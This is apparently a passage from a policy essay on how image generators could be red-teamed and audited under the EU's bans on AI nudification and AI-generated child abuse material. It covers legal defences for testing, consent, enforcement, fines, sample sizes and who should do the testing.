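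In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Eight members had manipulated images online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that combined their portrait or biography with a link to an AI tool. The audit shows that politicians are exposed to this abuse, but not which models people used.

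The law is clearer about lawful tests for CSAM than about failure rates. Under the recitals, the ban should not prevent red teaming to check compliance, provided that national law offers a defence. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an association of hotlines that receive reports of abuse material, describes this as a limited defence that can cover authorised testing. A tester still needs to know the law of the country concerned. An authorisation scheme like the UK's in each member state would be safer than leaving a company to raise the defence after police have found the images.

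Tests with adults need less special treatment, because the nudification ban doesn't cover images made with the subject's consent. That consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. Paid human models from outside the company, who can see the results and withdraw, would be a better choice than employees.

Most other harmful images, including forged payslips, false election photographs and graphic violence, fall outside these two bans. Since 2 December, image generators that were on the EU market before August must also mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The US and UK laws that Shultz and colleagues cite require platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours. Neither the marking duty nor these laws can replace a test before release, because they deal with images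 that have already been made.

Enforcement may be uneven. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services. This pressure on distributors may remove apps that advertise nudification, but it won't measure how often a general image generator can be made to do the same thing.

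### Who pays, and who does the testing

Testing costs fall hardest on small developers, because 3,000 trials cost about the same whether a product has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The EU's fines, by contrast, depend on company size. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine for violating the nudification ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000.

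Testing could follow a similar principle, but the number of images is a better guide than the number of employees. A service that makes 10,000 images a day and passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%, or 100 violations a day if every request were hostile. On the same assumption, a service that makes a million images a day and passes 3,000 trials could have a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 violations a day. The smaller service can therefore run a much smaller test and still risk fewer violations. Sharing test requests, labelled images and judges would reduce the cost further, though an authorised body would have to keep the sensitive material.

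This concession makes little sense for open-weight models. A tiny company can release a model that millions of people download, and it can't know how many images they will make. If the company can't afford a full test, it could use the staged release that Kamachee and colleagues suggest and hold back the weights until a funder or public institute has tested them.

Good evaluators are also scarce, and some people would rather have them work on more serious risks. Apollo's pilot alone will take six people four months. If that team could only either test whether a powerful model resists human control or count fake payslips from an image generator, the first would be the better use of its time.

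Much of the work of testing image generators requires different people from those who test text models. A team that studies deception in language models has no particular advantage in recognising an altered photograph or judging a forged bank statement. Image testing needs trained labellers, document examiners, child-protection specialists and someone who understands sampling. Image and text testing compete for money and for the attention of a company's safety staff, but much less for experts.

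A company could run the tests itself, generating and scoring the images, while an independent assessor chose the secret requests, relabelled a random sample and checked the published totals against the records. The auditors due under the White House accord could do some of that checking without becoming specialists in image generation. They would need access to the failed tests as well as the final report, and permission to say publicly if the company refused to provide either.
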